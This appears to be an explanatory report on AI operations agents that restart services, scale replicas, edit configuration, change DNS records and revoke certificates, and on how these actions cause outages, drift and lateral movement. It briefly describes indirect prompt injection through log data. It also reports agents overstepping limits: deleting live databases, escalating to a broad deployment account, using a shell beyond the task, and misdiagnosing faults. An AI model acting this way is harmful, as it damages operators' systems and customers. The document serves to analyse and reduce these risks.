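# AI agents with infrastructure control tools: outages, lateral movement and configuration drift

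## What can an agent do when it holds infrastructure control tools?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Some agents now work on live computer systems. They restart services, change how many copies of a program run, edit configuration, update the DNS records that connect names such as shop.example to network addresses, and revoke the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An *infrastructure control tool* is a function that an agent can call to make such a change. An *operations agent* is an agent that diagnoses and repairs live systems. Vendors also sell these as "SRE agents", after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running.

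Operations teams have used automation for decades, but a script does only what its author foresaw. An operations agent chooses its actions based on the alerts, logs, tickets and manuals it reads at the time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) sorts such systems into levels. An assistant at the lowest level can only read. An agent at a higher level may draft a change for someone else to apply, and one at the highest level makes changes continuously and checks the results itself. The review of 185 works found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much weaker evidence for agents that change things.

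### A small shop on Kubernetes

A small online shop, for example, might have a storefront where customers browse, a checkout service that takes orders, and a database of stock, all running on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. The shop's engineers specify what should run, and Kubernetes starts, stops and moves programs to match.

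Checkout runs as four identical copies, or *replicas*. If one crashes, the other three serve its customers while Kubernetes starts a replacement. Kubernetes accepts commands through its *control plane*. Customers' orders don't pass through the control plane, so checkout and the control plane can each fail while the other keeps working. Infrastructure control tools send their commands to the control plane, so one short command can reach every replica.

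The engineers keep a file in a version-controlled repository where they specify that the checkout service should have four replicas, each with 512 megabytes of memory. This is the *declared state*. The *live state* is the configuration currently in force on the cluster. A *reconciler* is software that repeatedly compares the two and changes the live state until it matches the declared state.

The shop has two such loops. The first runs inside Kubernetes and compares the number of running copies with a number stored in the cluster. If the stored number is four and only three copies are running, it starts another. The second is a separate program that copies the repository's file into the cluster, which in this shop happens only when somebody merges a change to the file. So if an agent tells the cluster to run two copies of checkout, Kubernetes will keep it at two, although the number in the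 file is still four.

A *service account* is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person and carries the program's permissions. Checkout's account can read one stored password and do nothing else. The agent's account needs broader permissions, because an account limited to checkout would be useless when the storefront fails. How much the broader permissions matter depends on the *blast radius* of each action, meaning the systems and users it can harm. Restarting checkout can harm the customers who are paying at that moment, while a wrong DNS record for the shop's domain can harm everyone who types the address, and possibly staff email too.

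### From an alert to a changed system

On a Friday evening checkout slows down. What follows is the usual path of a single tool call.

1. Monitoring software measures that orders are taking too long and sends the agent an alert.
2. The agent program passes the alert to the language model, along with its instructions and a list of tools. The model asks for some reading first, typically recent changes and a few queries of logs and measurements. Then it produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and a target: restart, checkout. The model has no connection of its own to the cluster. Text is all it produces.
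3. The agent program sends this text to a *tool server*, the program that exposes tools to the agent. It usually does so over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that came from the AI company Anthropic in November 2024.
4. The tool server translates the request into a Kubernetes command and attaches a credential, which proves that the command comes from the agent's service account.
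5. The control plane checks the credential, looks up whether that account may restart checkout, stores the change and replies that it has accepted the command.
6. Kubernetes replaces the four copies, a few at a time. The agent may already have its reply by then. "Accepted" means that the command was valid. It tells the agent nothing about whether customers can pay again.

At the fifth step, the platform can refuse the command, but it has only the account, the operation and the target to go on. The alert, the logs and the model's reasoning remain in the agent program. The agent may have diagnosed the fault correctly, misread a graph, or obeyed an *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hid in data the agent reads, such as an order note that ended up in the logs. The command can be identical in all three cases, and the control plane will treat it the same way. Engineers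 can add rules at this step, such as requiring at least two replicas of checkout. These rules help, but they can't take into account why the agent issued the command.

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) of Microsoft formally describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T is its set of tools, E is the environment in which the tools run, and P is the authority available there. Risk arises when this authority exceeds what the task needs and spreads through tool calls. Tools often get authority from where they run, for instance from a cloud key in the environment's settings, and Goel calls this ambient authority. The analysis assumes that every underlying system works exactly as designed, so harm doesn't require a software bug.

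### Five kinds of tool

Commands that look much alike to a tool server differ a good deal in their effects.

| Tool | What it changes | How fast | Who feels it | Is there an inverse action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Stops the running copies and starts new ones | Seconds to minutes | Users of that service | No. The service normally comes back, but anything it held only in memory is gone |
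| Change the number of replicas | How many copies share the load | Seconds to remove copies, sometimes minutes to add them | Users of the service, and of any database behind it | Yes: set the old number |
| Edit configuration | A setting such as a memory limit or a network rule | At once, or at the next restart | Everyone who depends on the setting | Yes, if somebody kept the old value |
| Update a DNS record | The address to which a name leads | Seconds to minutes at the source, up to days elsewhere, because other networks keep copies of the old answer | Everyone who uses the name, inside the company and outside | Yes, with the same delay |
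| Revoke a certificate | Whether browsers and programs trust a server's proof of identity | Minutes to days, since some software checks for revocation late or never | Everyone who connects to a server that uses the certificate | In practice no: somebody must issue and install a new one |

An inverse action restores a setting but not the orders that customers abandoned in the meantime. The last two rows also differ from the others in where their effects occur. The shop's engineers control every machine that a restart touches, but copies of a DNS answer are stored on machines that other people own.

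Each row of the table describes a narrow tool, which does one thing to a target the caller names. Many agents instead have a shell, which runs any command the model writes, so it can do everything in the table and much more. A narrow restart tool's own code limits what can happen even if its credential is too broad, whereas only the credential and the environment limit a shell. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, therefore advises teams in its guidance to give agents only narrowly scoped tools, for performance as well as security.

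An agent may use a shell even when narrower tools would do. Goel tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that had five tools, including file reading, file writing and a shell. The task needed only the file tools, but the agent used the shell in four of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to establish how often this happens, and a newer model might behave differently.

### How common such tools are

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a rough idea of the numbers. Stein collected public MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of such servers. A language model removed entries that weren't really tool servers, and this and other filters cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388. These offered 177,436 tools, all published between November 2024 and February 2026. The model then sorted the tools into those that read, those that reason and those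 that act on something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 labels and agreed with 81% of them.

Tools that take actions made up 36% of published tools, and their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. General tools, which Stein defines as tools that give access to an unconstrained environment such as a browser or a command line, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads.

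None of these figures counts infrastructure control tools separately. "Acting" includes editing a document or clicking on a web page, and browser and desktop tools drove most of the rise. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers. They record installations, so a tool that someone tried once counts the same as one that runs all day, and one installation counts as a use of every tool on the server. Private tools are missing, and a company's tools for its own production systems are quite likely to be private. Stein therefore treats the published set as a lower bound on what agents can do. The figures support the conclusion that developers now routinely install tools that let an agent change things, but they don't show how many of those agents can restart a production service.

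### What the cloud providers sell

There is better information about ready-made operations agents because their providers document the permissions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells AWS Ops Agent, formerly AWS DevOps Agent. When a customer activates it through the support console, AWS creates a role that gives the agent read-only permissions for investigation. AWS also gives it a view-only policy on Kubernetes clusters. In an older version of the documentation, AWS told customers who wrote their own permissions to avoid any "that allow resource modification or deletion".

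According to AWS's *What's new*, the product's change log, the agent gained "directed actions" on 25 August 2026, which are operations that a person explicitly asks it to perform. Read-only operations are on by default, while those that create or modify resources are off until the customer enables them. The agent presents a proposal with the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps, and nothing runs until somebody approves it.

 

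In plain terms, AWS leaves the last decision on every change to a person at the customer's end.

A customer who lets the agent make changes gives it a second role. AWS's ready-made policy for this role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every operation on every resource, except in nine services that deal with accounts, identities and logins. Amazon's DNS and certificate services are not among the nine, so the policy as written covers all five rows of the table.

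In practice the agent can do much less than its role allows. AWS's guide, quoted in Takayama (2026), *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, describes the role as a ceiling on the agent's permissions. For each approved action, AWS issues a temporary credential that covers only that operation and its target, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. Takayama tested this by breaking a demonstration network in two ways. The agent could not restore a missing firewall rule for a database because the operation was not on the list, even though the role allowed it. It did add a missing network route after one approval, and the application recovered. AWS also blocks deletions, regardless of what the role allows or who approves them.

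These limits change over time. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, counted nine versions of the default read permissions between late March and early July, and the latest versions only added permissions. AWS's *Document history* shows that on 20 November the company published guidance on expanded directed actions for outside services, including GitHub and GitLab, where many teams keep their declared state.

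Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has Reader permissions by default. At the higher level, Privileged, it can carry out approved actions directly, such as restarting containers or scaling resources. If someone asks a Reader-level agent to restart a service, it requests an administrator's authorization, acts with the administrator's permissions and then, according to Microsoft, returns to its own identity. A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks before it acts. A customer can therefore give the agent more freedom through either setting, and the permission level alone doesn't show how much the agent does without asking.

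An agent can also change infrastructure more slowly, by first editing the declared state, the file that describes the infrastructure. In an AWS walkthrough, a coding agent with shell access takes the proposed fix, edits this file and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for a colleague to review. Once a developer approves it, the normal deployment pipeline makes the change.

### Three risks in one call

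An *outage* is a period when users can't use a service. Stein notes that agents in production have already deleted live databases. *Configuration drift* is a difference between declared and live state that nobody intended to keep. *Lateral movement* is an attacker's progress from one compromised system or identity to others it can reach.

A single call can cause an outage, create configuration drift and open a path for lateral movement. Suppose checkout's log fills with "permission denied" errors because its service account can no longer read the stored password. The agent edits checkout's configuration to run it under the account that the shop's deployment software uses, which has permission to change anything in the cluster. The errors stop. But Kubernetes has to replace all four copies of checkout to apply the edit, and the new ones start with empty caches in the busiest hour of the week.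 Their queries overload the stock database, and customers can't pay. The repository still lists the old account, so the live state no longer matches it, and the mismatch lasts until somebody merges an unrelated change and unknowingly undoes the edit. Until then, anyone who breaks into checkout, which faces the public internet, can also use the deployment account to change the rest of the cluster.

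## How can a restart, a scaling change or a configuration edit take down a healthy service?

Restarts, scaling changes and configuration edits are routine, and most go unnoticed because services have spare capacity. Suppose the shop's storefront runs as ten replicas that can each answer 400 requests a second, or 4,000 in total. On a busy evening, customers send 3,000 requests a second.

### Restarts

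Kubernetes normally restarts a service a few replicas at a time, which is called a rolling restart. According to Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, up to 25% of the replicas, rounded down, may be unavailable at once by default. With ten replicas, at least eight stay available, and they can answer 3,200 requests a second, which is enough. Kubernetes may also start up to three extra replicas during the change. But if a team has chosen the "Recreate" setting, Kubernetes stops every old replica before it starts a new one, so the same restart takes the whole storefront offline.

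Even a rolling restart can lose work. When Kubernetes removes a replica, the program begins to shut down while the control plane is still removing its address from the list of those that receive traffic, so new requests can reach a replica that is already shutting down. When the grace period ends, Kubernetes kills the program, along with any request it hasn't finished. The guide *Kubernetes rolling updates and zero-downtime deployments* divides a 30-second grace period into 15 seconds of waiting before shutdown, 10 for finishing open requests and 5 in reserve. On that schedule, a job that takes a minute would be killed before it finished.

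The replacement starts with an empty cache, so it has to fetch from the database what the old replica had in memory. Suppose it can answer only 300 requests a second until the cache fills. At the first step of the rolling restart, eight warm replicas answer 3,200 requests a second. At the second step, two of the eight are new and the total falls to 3,000, which exactly matches the load. At the third, four are new and the total is 2,800. A restart that looked safe therefore fails halfway through, unless Kubernetes waits for the caches to fill before it continues. Kubernetes continues when the new replicas report that they are ready, and the team defines what "ready" means. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* recommends a check that passes only after the burst of work at startup has subsided.

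Reconnection adds to the load. Many programs keep connections open for hours, because opening one requires agreeing on encryption keys and often logging in. When a replica stops, all its clients reconnect at about the same moment. If two of ten replicas stop, a fifth of the clients have to reconnect. If somebody deletes all ten at once, every client has to reconnect, and the new replicas must handle them all with empty caches.

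In a database, one replica is often the leader, which accepts all changes and copies them to the others. If the leader stops, nobody can save anything for the seconds it takes the others to detect this and elect a new one. An election needs a majority, so a group of three can lose one replica and still elect a leader. If an agent deletes two at once, the third can't elect a leader, and the shop can't take orders until another replica returns.

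### What a disruption budget covers

Kubernetes lets a team set a *disruption budget*, such as a rule that at least eight storefront replicas must stay available. According to Kubernetes' *Disruptions*, the budget limits only *evictions*, the requests that properly designed tools send when they empty a machine for maintenance, so it does not protect the storefront from every command. In the table, a *deployment* is Kubernetes' stored description of a service, including how many replicas it should have.

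| Action | Does the budget limit it? | What else limits it? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty a machine by eviction | Yes. Kubernetes refuses an eviction that would break the budget | – |
| Rolling restart or update | No, though replicas that are down count against the budget | The deployment's own update setting, by default 25% unavailable |
| Delete replicas directly | No | Nothing. Kubernetes starts replacements afterwards |
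| Delete the whole deployment | No | Nothing, and no replacements follow |
| Lower the number of replicas | No. The lower number becomes the intended one | Nothing, though an autoscaler may raise it again |

An agent with a shell can use any of these routes. If it restarts the storefront by deleting all ten replicas at once, customers can't use the storefront until Kubernetes has started replacements. A few minutes later, the cluster will look just as it would after a rolling restart.

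An agent may also delete replicas because eviction didn't work. Sometimes Kubernetes refuses every eviction, for instance because new replicas never become ready. For this case, Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* suggests either pausing the automation and investigating, or waiting a while and then deleting the replica directly. Direct deletion works because it ignores the disruption budget. An agent that follows the second suggestion is acting as documented, but it removes a replica when the service has none to spare. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563*, which proposes a new interface, describes the budget as the only standard tool that application owners have against eviction.

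### Scaling

Scaling the storefront to seven replicas limits it to 2,800 requests a second, 200 fewer than it needs to handle. Nothing looks broken at first, because the command is valid, all seven replicas are healthy, and Kubernetes will keep the number at seven.

If the team runs an *autoscaler*, it may correct the mistake. Every 15 seconds, the Kubernetes autoscaler multiplies the current number of replicas by the ratio of measured load to target load, and rounds up. If the target is for processors to be 60% busy and all seven replicas are at 100%, it raises the number to 12, since 7 × 100/60 is 11.7. To avoid overreacting, by default it ignores deviations of less than 10%, and before removing replicas it uses the highest number it calculated in the past five minutes. An agent's scaling command bypasses these safeguards and takes effect at once, even if the agent is responding to a 30-second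 lull.

Scaling to zero is worse, because it switches the autoscaler off. If the autoscaler's minimum is above zero, Kubernetes treats the change as maintenance, and the autoscaler does nothing until somebody manually changes either the replica count or the minimum. An agent can have a good reason to scale to zero, since the Kubernetes documentation recommends it for databases and other services with stored data, to shut replicas down in order before deleting their StatefulSet. But if the agent runs out of time before scaling back up, the service stays off.

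Too many replicas can also cause an outage. Suppose each storefront and checkout replica holds 20 connections to the stock database, which accepts 300. Ten storefront replicas use 200 and four checkout replicas use 80. An eleventh storefront replica takes the last 20, and a twelfth gets none, so the autoscaler's correction from seven to 12 would use up the database's connections. The next checkout replica that restarts can't get its connections back, and customers can see the products but can't pay for them. Monitoring will now show errors from an overworked storefront, and the obvious remedy, adding replicas, would make the shortage worse.

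### Configuration edits

A configuration edit can reach every replica, but how quickly depends on where the setting is stored. Kubernetes starts a rolling update only when somebody changes the deployment's template, which describes what each replica should run, so settings in the template reach two replicas at a time. If the new value stops the program from starting, the update stalls with eight old replicas still running, enough to answer 3,200 requests a second. By default, Kubernetes flags the problem after ten minutes. This protection works well against values that are obviously wrong.

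A rolling update doesn't protect against a configuration value that lets the program start but then fails in use, such as a wrong address for a payment provider. Each new replica passes its readiness check, so the update continues until all of them have the bad value.

Many teams also keep shared settings outside the template, and editing them doesn't start a rolling update. If the programs check for new values while they run, all ten replicas may switch within seconds. If they read settings only at startup, the edit has no effect until the next restart, perhaps days later, and the restart will then seem to be the cause of any failure. Undoing the last update won't help, because that restores the template but not the shared setting.

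One of the most dangerous edits is removing the replica count from a configuration file, which Kubernetes recommends when a team starts using an autoscaler, so that the file and the autoscaler don't set conflicting counts. The default count is one, so if somebody simply deletes the line and applies the file, all replicas except one begin to shut down, leaving the storefront with capacity for 400 requests a second. The Kubernetes documentation warns about this and gives two ways to avoid it. An agent that knows the recommendation but not the warning would just delete the line, and any reviewer might approve such a small change.

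*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), a study from before operations agents, examined high-severity incidents in a large cloud service. According to Satarin's 2023 slides, *How to Fight Production Incidents*, the service was Microsoft Teams, and code bugs caused 27.0% of the 152 incidents and configuration bugs 12.5%. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites the combined 39.5% as evidence that many incidents start with a change to the system itself. But about two thirds of that figure comes from code bugs, and an agent with only a configuration tool can't change code. The sample also comes from one service in 2020 and 2021, and it excludes roughly 35% of incidents because they had no complete report.

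The study also helps explain why teams want agents to have these tools. Engineers ended 22.4% of the incidents by rolling back a change and 21.1% by changing infrastructure, for example by adding capacity. They ended only 7.9% with a code fix. For configuration bugs, they rolled back a change in 47% of cases and corrected the setting in 21%.

### When an overload outlasts its cause

With seven replicas, the storefront can't handle 200 of the requests arriving each second, about 7% of the load. Far more than 7% of customers can see errors, and the service may not recover even after somebody restores the other three replicas.

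Suppose each client waits one second for an answer. Each second, the 200 requests that the replicas can't answer join a queue, and after 14 seconds the queue holds 2,800, a full second's work. By the time a replica reaches a new request, the client has given up, so the replicas are working at full capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for.

Clients usually retry requests that fail. If every attempt times out and each client retries three times, each request becomes four attempts, so 3,000 requests a second become 12,000 attempts a second. Suppose the agent or a person then notices the mistake and restores ten replicas. Those replicas can handle only 4,000 attempts a second, so the overload continues even though its original cause is gone. Keeping up would take 30 replicas, which would need 600 connections to a database that accepts 300.

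The overload can end directly in two ways. The load can fall below 1,000 requests a second, since ten replicas can handle exactly 4,000 attempts a second and each request is attempted four times. Or the retries can stop, which brings the load back to 3,000 requests a second. Even then, a backlog remains. If seven replicas faced the full 12,000 attempts a second for one minute and nothing limited the queue, 552,000 attempts would be waiting. Ten replicas with spare capacity for 1,000 requests a second would need more than nine minutes to clear them. A restart at that point would clear the queue at once.

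The calculation assumes that:

- traffic spreads evenly, and each replica always handles exactly 400 attempts a second;
- customers keep sending 3,000 new requests a second, and all clients retry three times without longer and longer pauses in between;
- replicas take attempts in order of arrival, and an abandoned attempt costs as much work as a useful one.

The last assumption matters most. If the replicas could detect abandoned attempts and skip them without using any capacity, seven replicas would serve 2,800 of every 3,000 customers and ten would soon serve everybody, however often clients retried. Real services fall somewhere in between because some attempts succeed and many systems limit their queues, so the factor of four is a worst case.

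Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the framework, treats the loop that sustains the overload as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. The paper's list of possible contributors includes retries, caching and slow error handling, though Brooker (2021) considers it far from complete. On this view, the agent is less to blame for the storefront's overload. With three retries per client, any load above 1,000 was already dangerous even with all ten replicas running. The scaling command triggered the overload, but a brief network fault might have done the same.

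Such failures are rare. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), whose authors include employees of a large cloud provider, says existing safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. But those safeguards include retries, which make a metastable failure worse.

The paper's example of a sustaining effect is a "retry storm", and *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) describes how such a storm keeps a system from clearing its backlog.

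### A metastable failure built for testing

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents diagnose and repair faults in live test systems, including deliberately created failures of this kind. For one problem, the researchers set the calls between parts of a hotel reservation application to time out after 50 milliseconds and retry 30 times. They sent the application 3,000 requests a second, then briefly stressed the processors. Responses took longer than 50 milliseconds, so the calls timed out and retried together, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the stress ended. In the worst case, calculated as for the storefront, 31 attempts per request would make 93,000 attempts a second.

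The metastable problems in SREGym also include a constraint such as a cap on processor time or memory. The cap produces no error message, so an agent can find it only by checking the deployment's configuration. To fully repair the service, agents must lift the cap and restart the application. In the tests, agents usually found the faulty application setting but almost never the cap, and no agent worked out how the two interacted.

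Some agents still ended the overload by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services, which cleared the accumulated retries. In a different problem, a setting made programs spend too much time reclaiming memory. One agent blamed a nonexistent network delay, proposed removing it, and never restarted anything, so the overload continued. A rule that forbids agents to restart overloaded services would therefore sometimes prevent them from fixing the problem.

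### What an agent adds to ordinary operator error

People also make all the mistakes described so far. Researchers have suggested several ways agents might make them more often or with worse results, and the evidence for these varies a lot.

The best-supported explanation is that agents act on the first plausible anomaly they find. Clark and colleagues observed this in every agent they tested, but don't report how often it happened. In one problem, the frontend of a test shop was missing a setting. Neither Stratus, a research operations agent, nor Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run. Stratus found a low memory limit on another service, took it for the cause and raised it. A memory limit is part of the template, so an edit like this also restarts a healthy service. In another problem, the database password was wrong. One agent mentioned the password several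 times as a possible cause but still blamed memory. These agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may do better.

When the system had no unrelated disturbances, Stratus on Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. With disturbances, the difference almost disappeared, perhaps because the agent often ran out of time. Stratus can undo a failed attempt before it tries again, so its changes don't have to accumulate. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex relied more on restarts. Between 29% and 40% of their state-changing commands were of the type that restarts a deployment.

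None of these studies measured whether repeated restarts prolong an outage, but they plausibly could. If the storefront's caches need ten minutes to fill and an agent checks after two, it will find the service slow. If it then restarts the service again, the caches empty and the overload continues, which could prompt another restart.

The danger of agents acting too fast is so far theoretical. Bilal and colleagues list "unrestrained execution" among the new types of failure that language models bring to operations, and an agent can issue a series of commands before a human colleague has read the first alert. In tests, though, agents have been fairly slow to act. Those in SREGym ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. In SRE-Marathon, where faults keep arriving for an hour, Tian and colleagues counted 179 changes over three runs by a simple rule-based script with no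 language model, while the busiest agent running on Kimi K2.5 made 69. Both benchmarks limit the agents' time, and SRE-Marathon also limits how many changes they can make, so agents might act faster elsewhere.

He and Yu (2026) argue in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that stale readings are also a risk, because agents can act on cached or outdated measurements and make changes that no longer suit the system. If the storefront's agent reads an hourly average of 2,600 requests a second, seven replicas look sufficient, with room for 200 more, but the current load is 3,000. A person looking at the same average could make the same mistake, but might also know that it is Friday evening and expect more traffic.

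He and Yu also warn that an agent may confuse staging (the copy of a system that a team uses for tests) with production (the one that customers use) because the names are similar. They support this with reasoning and invented scenarios. Their experiments test whether other models can catch unsafe proposals, and don't measure how often agents mix up the two environments. For example, a team might scale a staging storefront to zero overnight to save money. If an agent runs the same command with the production name, it takes the live store offline, and the autoscaler won't scale it back up.

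## Why are mistakes with DNS records and certificates hard to reverse?

Mistakes with DNS records and certificates are hard to reverse because internet providers keep copies of DNS answers and browsers keep data on revoked certificates, and a company can't change either. Engineers can undo a scaling mistake because it is on the company's own machines.

### Why a corrected DNS record keeps misdirecting people

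A customer's browser finds the IP address of shop.example by querying a *resolver*, a server that looks up names for many users. The resolver usually belongs to an internet provider, an employer or a company such as Google. If it doesn't already have the address, it follows a chain of servers to the shop's *authoritative server*, which holds the shop's DNS records.

Each DNS record comes with a *time-to-live* (TTL) in seconds. As Wessels (2023) explains in *Caching Resolution Failures*, resolvers can store the record and reuse it until the TTL runs out. But a tool that updates a record changes only the authoritative server, which can't recall the stored copies. A few large public resolvers have a web page where anyone can request a fresh lookup, but most don't.

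Suppose the storefront's DNS record has a TTL of one hour. At minute 0 an agent replaces the address with a wrong one, and at minute 10 somebody corrects it. A resolver that fetched the record five minutes before the mistake keeps the right address until minute 55, when the record is already correct again, so its users never notice. A resolver that fetched the record just before minute 10 sends its users to the wrong address until almost minute 70.

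If busy resolvers each refresh their copy once an hour, at evenly spread times, a sixth of them will do so during the ten minutes when the record is wrong. A sixth of the customers then can't reach the shop for a full hour, while the rest are unaffected. Averaged over all customers, the outage lasts ten minutes, the same as it would without caching.

This makes the mistake hard to judge from one place. If the agent's own resolver still holds the old, correct address, the agent will find the shop working at minute 5. If it holds the wrong one, the agent may conclude at minute 15 that the correction failed and edit the record again. If the second edit is also wrong, another hour-long wait begins.

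Lowering the TTL helps only if the team does it before the mistake, because existing copies keep the TTL they came with. If the team lowers it to one minute at least an hour before a planned change, the last wrong copy expires one minute after engineers correct the record. If the wrong address belongs to the shop, engineers can also put a server there that forwards customers to the right one.

### Why a deleted record can outlast its restoration

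Resolvers also cache the fact that a name doesn't exist, which is called *negative caching*. The standard *Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)* (Andrews, 1998) requires this of every resolver that caches anything. The deleted record can't supply a TTL for the negative answer, so the resolver takes one from a separate record that describes the whole domain. Andrews recommends that resolvers keep negative answers for at most one to three hours by default, and warns that values above a day have caused problems.

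A team that chooses a short TTL for safety can therefore still face a long outage. Suppose the storefront's record has a TTL of five minutes, while negative answers for the domain last three hours. An agent deletes the record at minute 0 and restores it at minute 10. Every busy resolver's cached copy expires within the first five minutes, so the resolver queries again during the gap, receives the answer that the name doesn't exist, and may cache that answer for three hours. Nearly all customers lose access to the storefront until about minute 180, and a few until minute 190. With a one-hour TTL on the record, only a sixth of the busy resolvers would have queried during the gap.

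An agent can accidentally open such a gap if it changes an address in two calls, first removing the old record and then creating the new one. Many DNS services accept both steps as a single change, which avoids the gap. Resolvers can remember a deletion for longer than a crash of the authoritative server, since Andrews allows them to cache a server failure for no more than five minutes.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

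On 20 October 2025, conventional automation software at AWS, with no AI agent involved, emptied the DNS record of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the resulting outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two programs act in a particular order.

A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that DynamoDB's name should point to. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans.

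1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but by now it was out of date.
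4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The slow Enactor's plan was among them, and all the addresses in DynamoDB's record disappeared with it.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

The record went empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified DNS as the source after 50 minutes and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as cached answers expired.

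The DNS fault lasted less than three hours, but the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses DynamoDB to track its physical servers. During the fault, its records of which servers were available gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's management software tried to renew them all at once, but the attempts timed out and the software queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected hosts, which cleared the queues.

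New virtual machines then waited for their network settings, and automatic health checks failed on some that were healthy. The checks repeatedly removed working capacity from DNS and restored it, until engineers switched off part of the automation at 9:36 a.m. According to heise's *AWS Outage*, the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Some AWS customers also couldn't sign in to the console they would have used to make repairs, and they couldn't open support cases until 2:40 a.m.

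The stale check is the most relevant detail for agents, because an operations agent's readings can also go out of date while it reasons. A safer tool would apply a change only if the record still held the value the agent had read. The outage shows that one automated deletion can empty an important record immediately and that the automation may then be unable to repair it, though it doesn't show that agents are more likely than scripts to make this mistake. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections.

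### Why nobody can undo a revocation

A wrong DNS answer eventually expires, but a public certificate, once revoked, never becomes valid again.

A certificate ties a name such as shop.example to a cryptographic key. The shop's server holds the private half of the key and uses it at the start of each connection to prove its identity. A *certificate authority* (CA), an organisation that browsers trust, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. The check often relies on a DNS record, so whoever controls a domain's DNS can usually obtain new certificates for it. If a browser rejects the certificate, the customer sees a security warning instead of the shop.

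A certificate authority revokes a certificate by publishing a notice, before the certificate expires, that nobody should trust it any more. This is the right response when someone has stolen the private key. An agent could also request revocation by mistake, for example if it is clearing out old certificates and confuses the one in use with its predecessor.

The CA might not question such a request. *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the common rules that CAs and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum, require a CA to revoke an ordinary certificate within 24 hours if its owner asks in writing, even without a reason. They also forbid the CA to suspend a certificate temporarily or to remove a revocation notice before the certificate expires. Browsers and other programs keep their own copies of these notices, so even if a CA could withdraw one, some programs would go on rejecting the certificate.

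The shop therefore needs a new certificate and has to install it everywhere that used the old one. Issuing one can take minutes, but installation is easier to get wrong, as the monitoring company 12happy describes in *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026). Web servers usually read a certificate only when they start or reload, so they keep using the old one until then, even if the new file is on disk. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, may hold a separate copy that somebody uploaded by hand. If one of several servers misses the update, some customers still get the old certificate.

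A mass revocation in October 2026 illustrates the work of replacing certificates. GoDaddy, a large issuer, revoked 403,643 certificates after an error in its documentation, and browsers stopped trusting some government sites, according to Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*. One affected customer, the software company Etail Solutions, told users in a status notice that nobody had compromised its certificate, but it still had to obtain and deploy a new one for its web application and API. Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026) reproduces the notice.

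### How browsers and programs find out

Software can learn that a certificate has been revoked by downloading the CA's list of revoked certificates, or by asking the CA about a single certificate through a protocol called OCSP. A browser maker can also collect this data and send it to users in advance, as Mozilla (2022) planned for Firefox, so that the browser doesn't depend on the CA's servers while it opens a page. Browser makers can also act without the CA. In October 2026 they blocked weak certificates from the issuer eMudhra, as Geller (2026) reports in *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites*.

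The CA/Browser Forum's rules recommend that software check for revocation but don't require it. They also give the certificate authority up to 24 hours after the owner's request to revoke the certificate, and another 24 hours to publish an updated revocation list. An OCSP response may be valid for up to ten days, so a program that received the response "good" just before the revocation could accept the certificate until about eleven days after the request.

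This delay is dangerous if an attacker has the key, but when an agent has revoked the certificate by mistake, it gives engineers time to install a replacement, provided they know they need one. Many command-line tools don't check for revocation unless the user asks them to. An agent that tests the shop with such a tool will find it working, while some customers already see warnings. Others may not see warnings until days later, when nobody connects the problem with the agent's revocation.

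### Leaf and intermediate certificates

The shop's certificate is a *leaf*. A CA normally signs leaves with an *intermediate* certificate, which was signed with a *root* certificate. Browsers have a built-in list of roots and follow the signatures from the leaf up to one of them. If a CA revokes an intermediate, browsers can no longer follow valid signatures from any leaf below it to the root.

Companies also use certificates inside their own networks. In the shop, checkout and the stock database might each present a certificate before they exchange data, so that an intruder can't pose as either. The shop would typically issue these itself, from a private CA.

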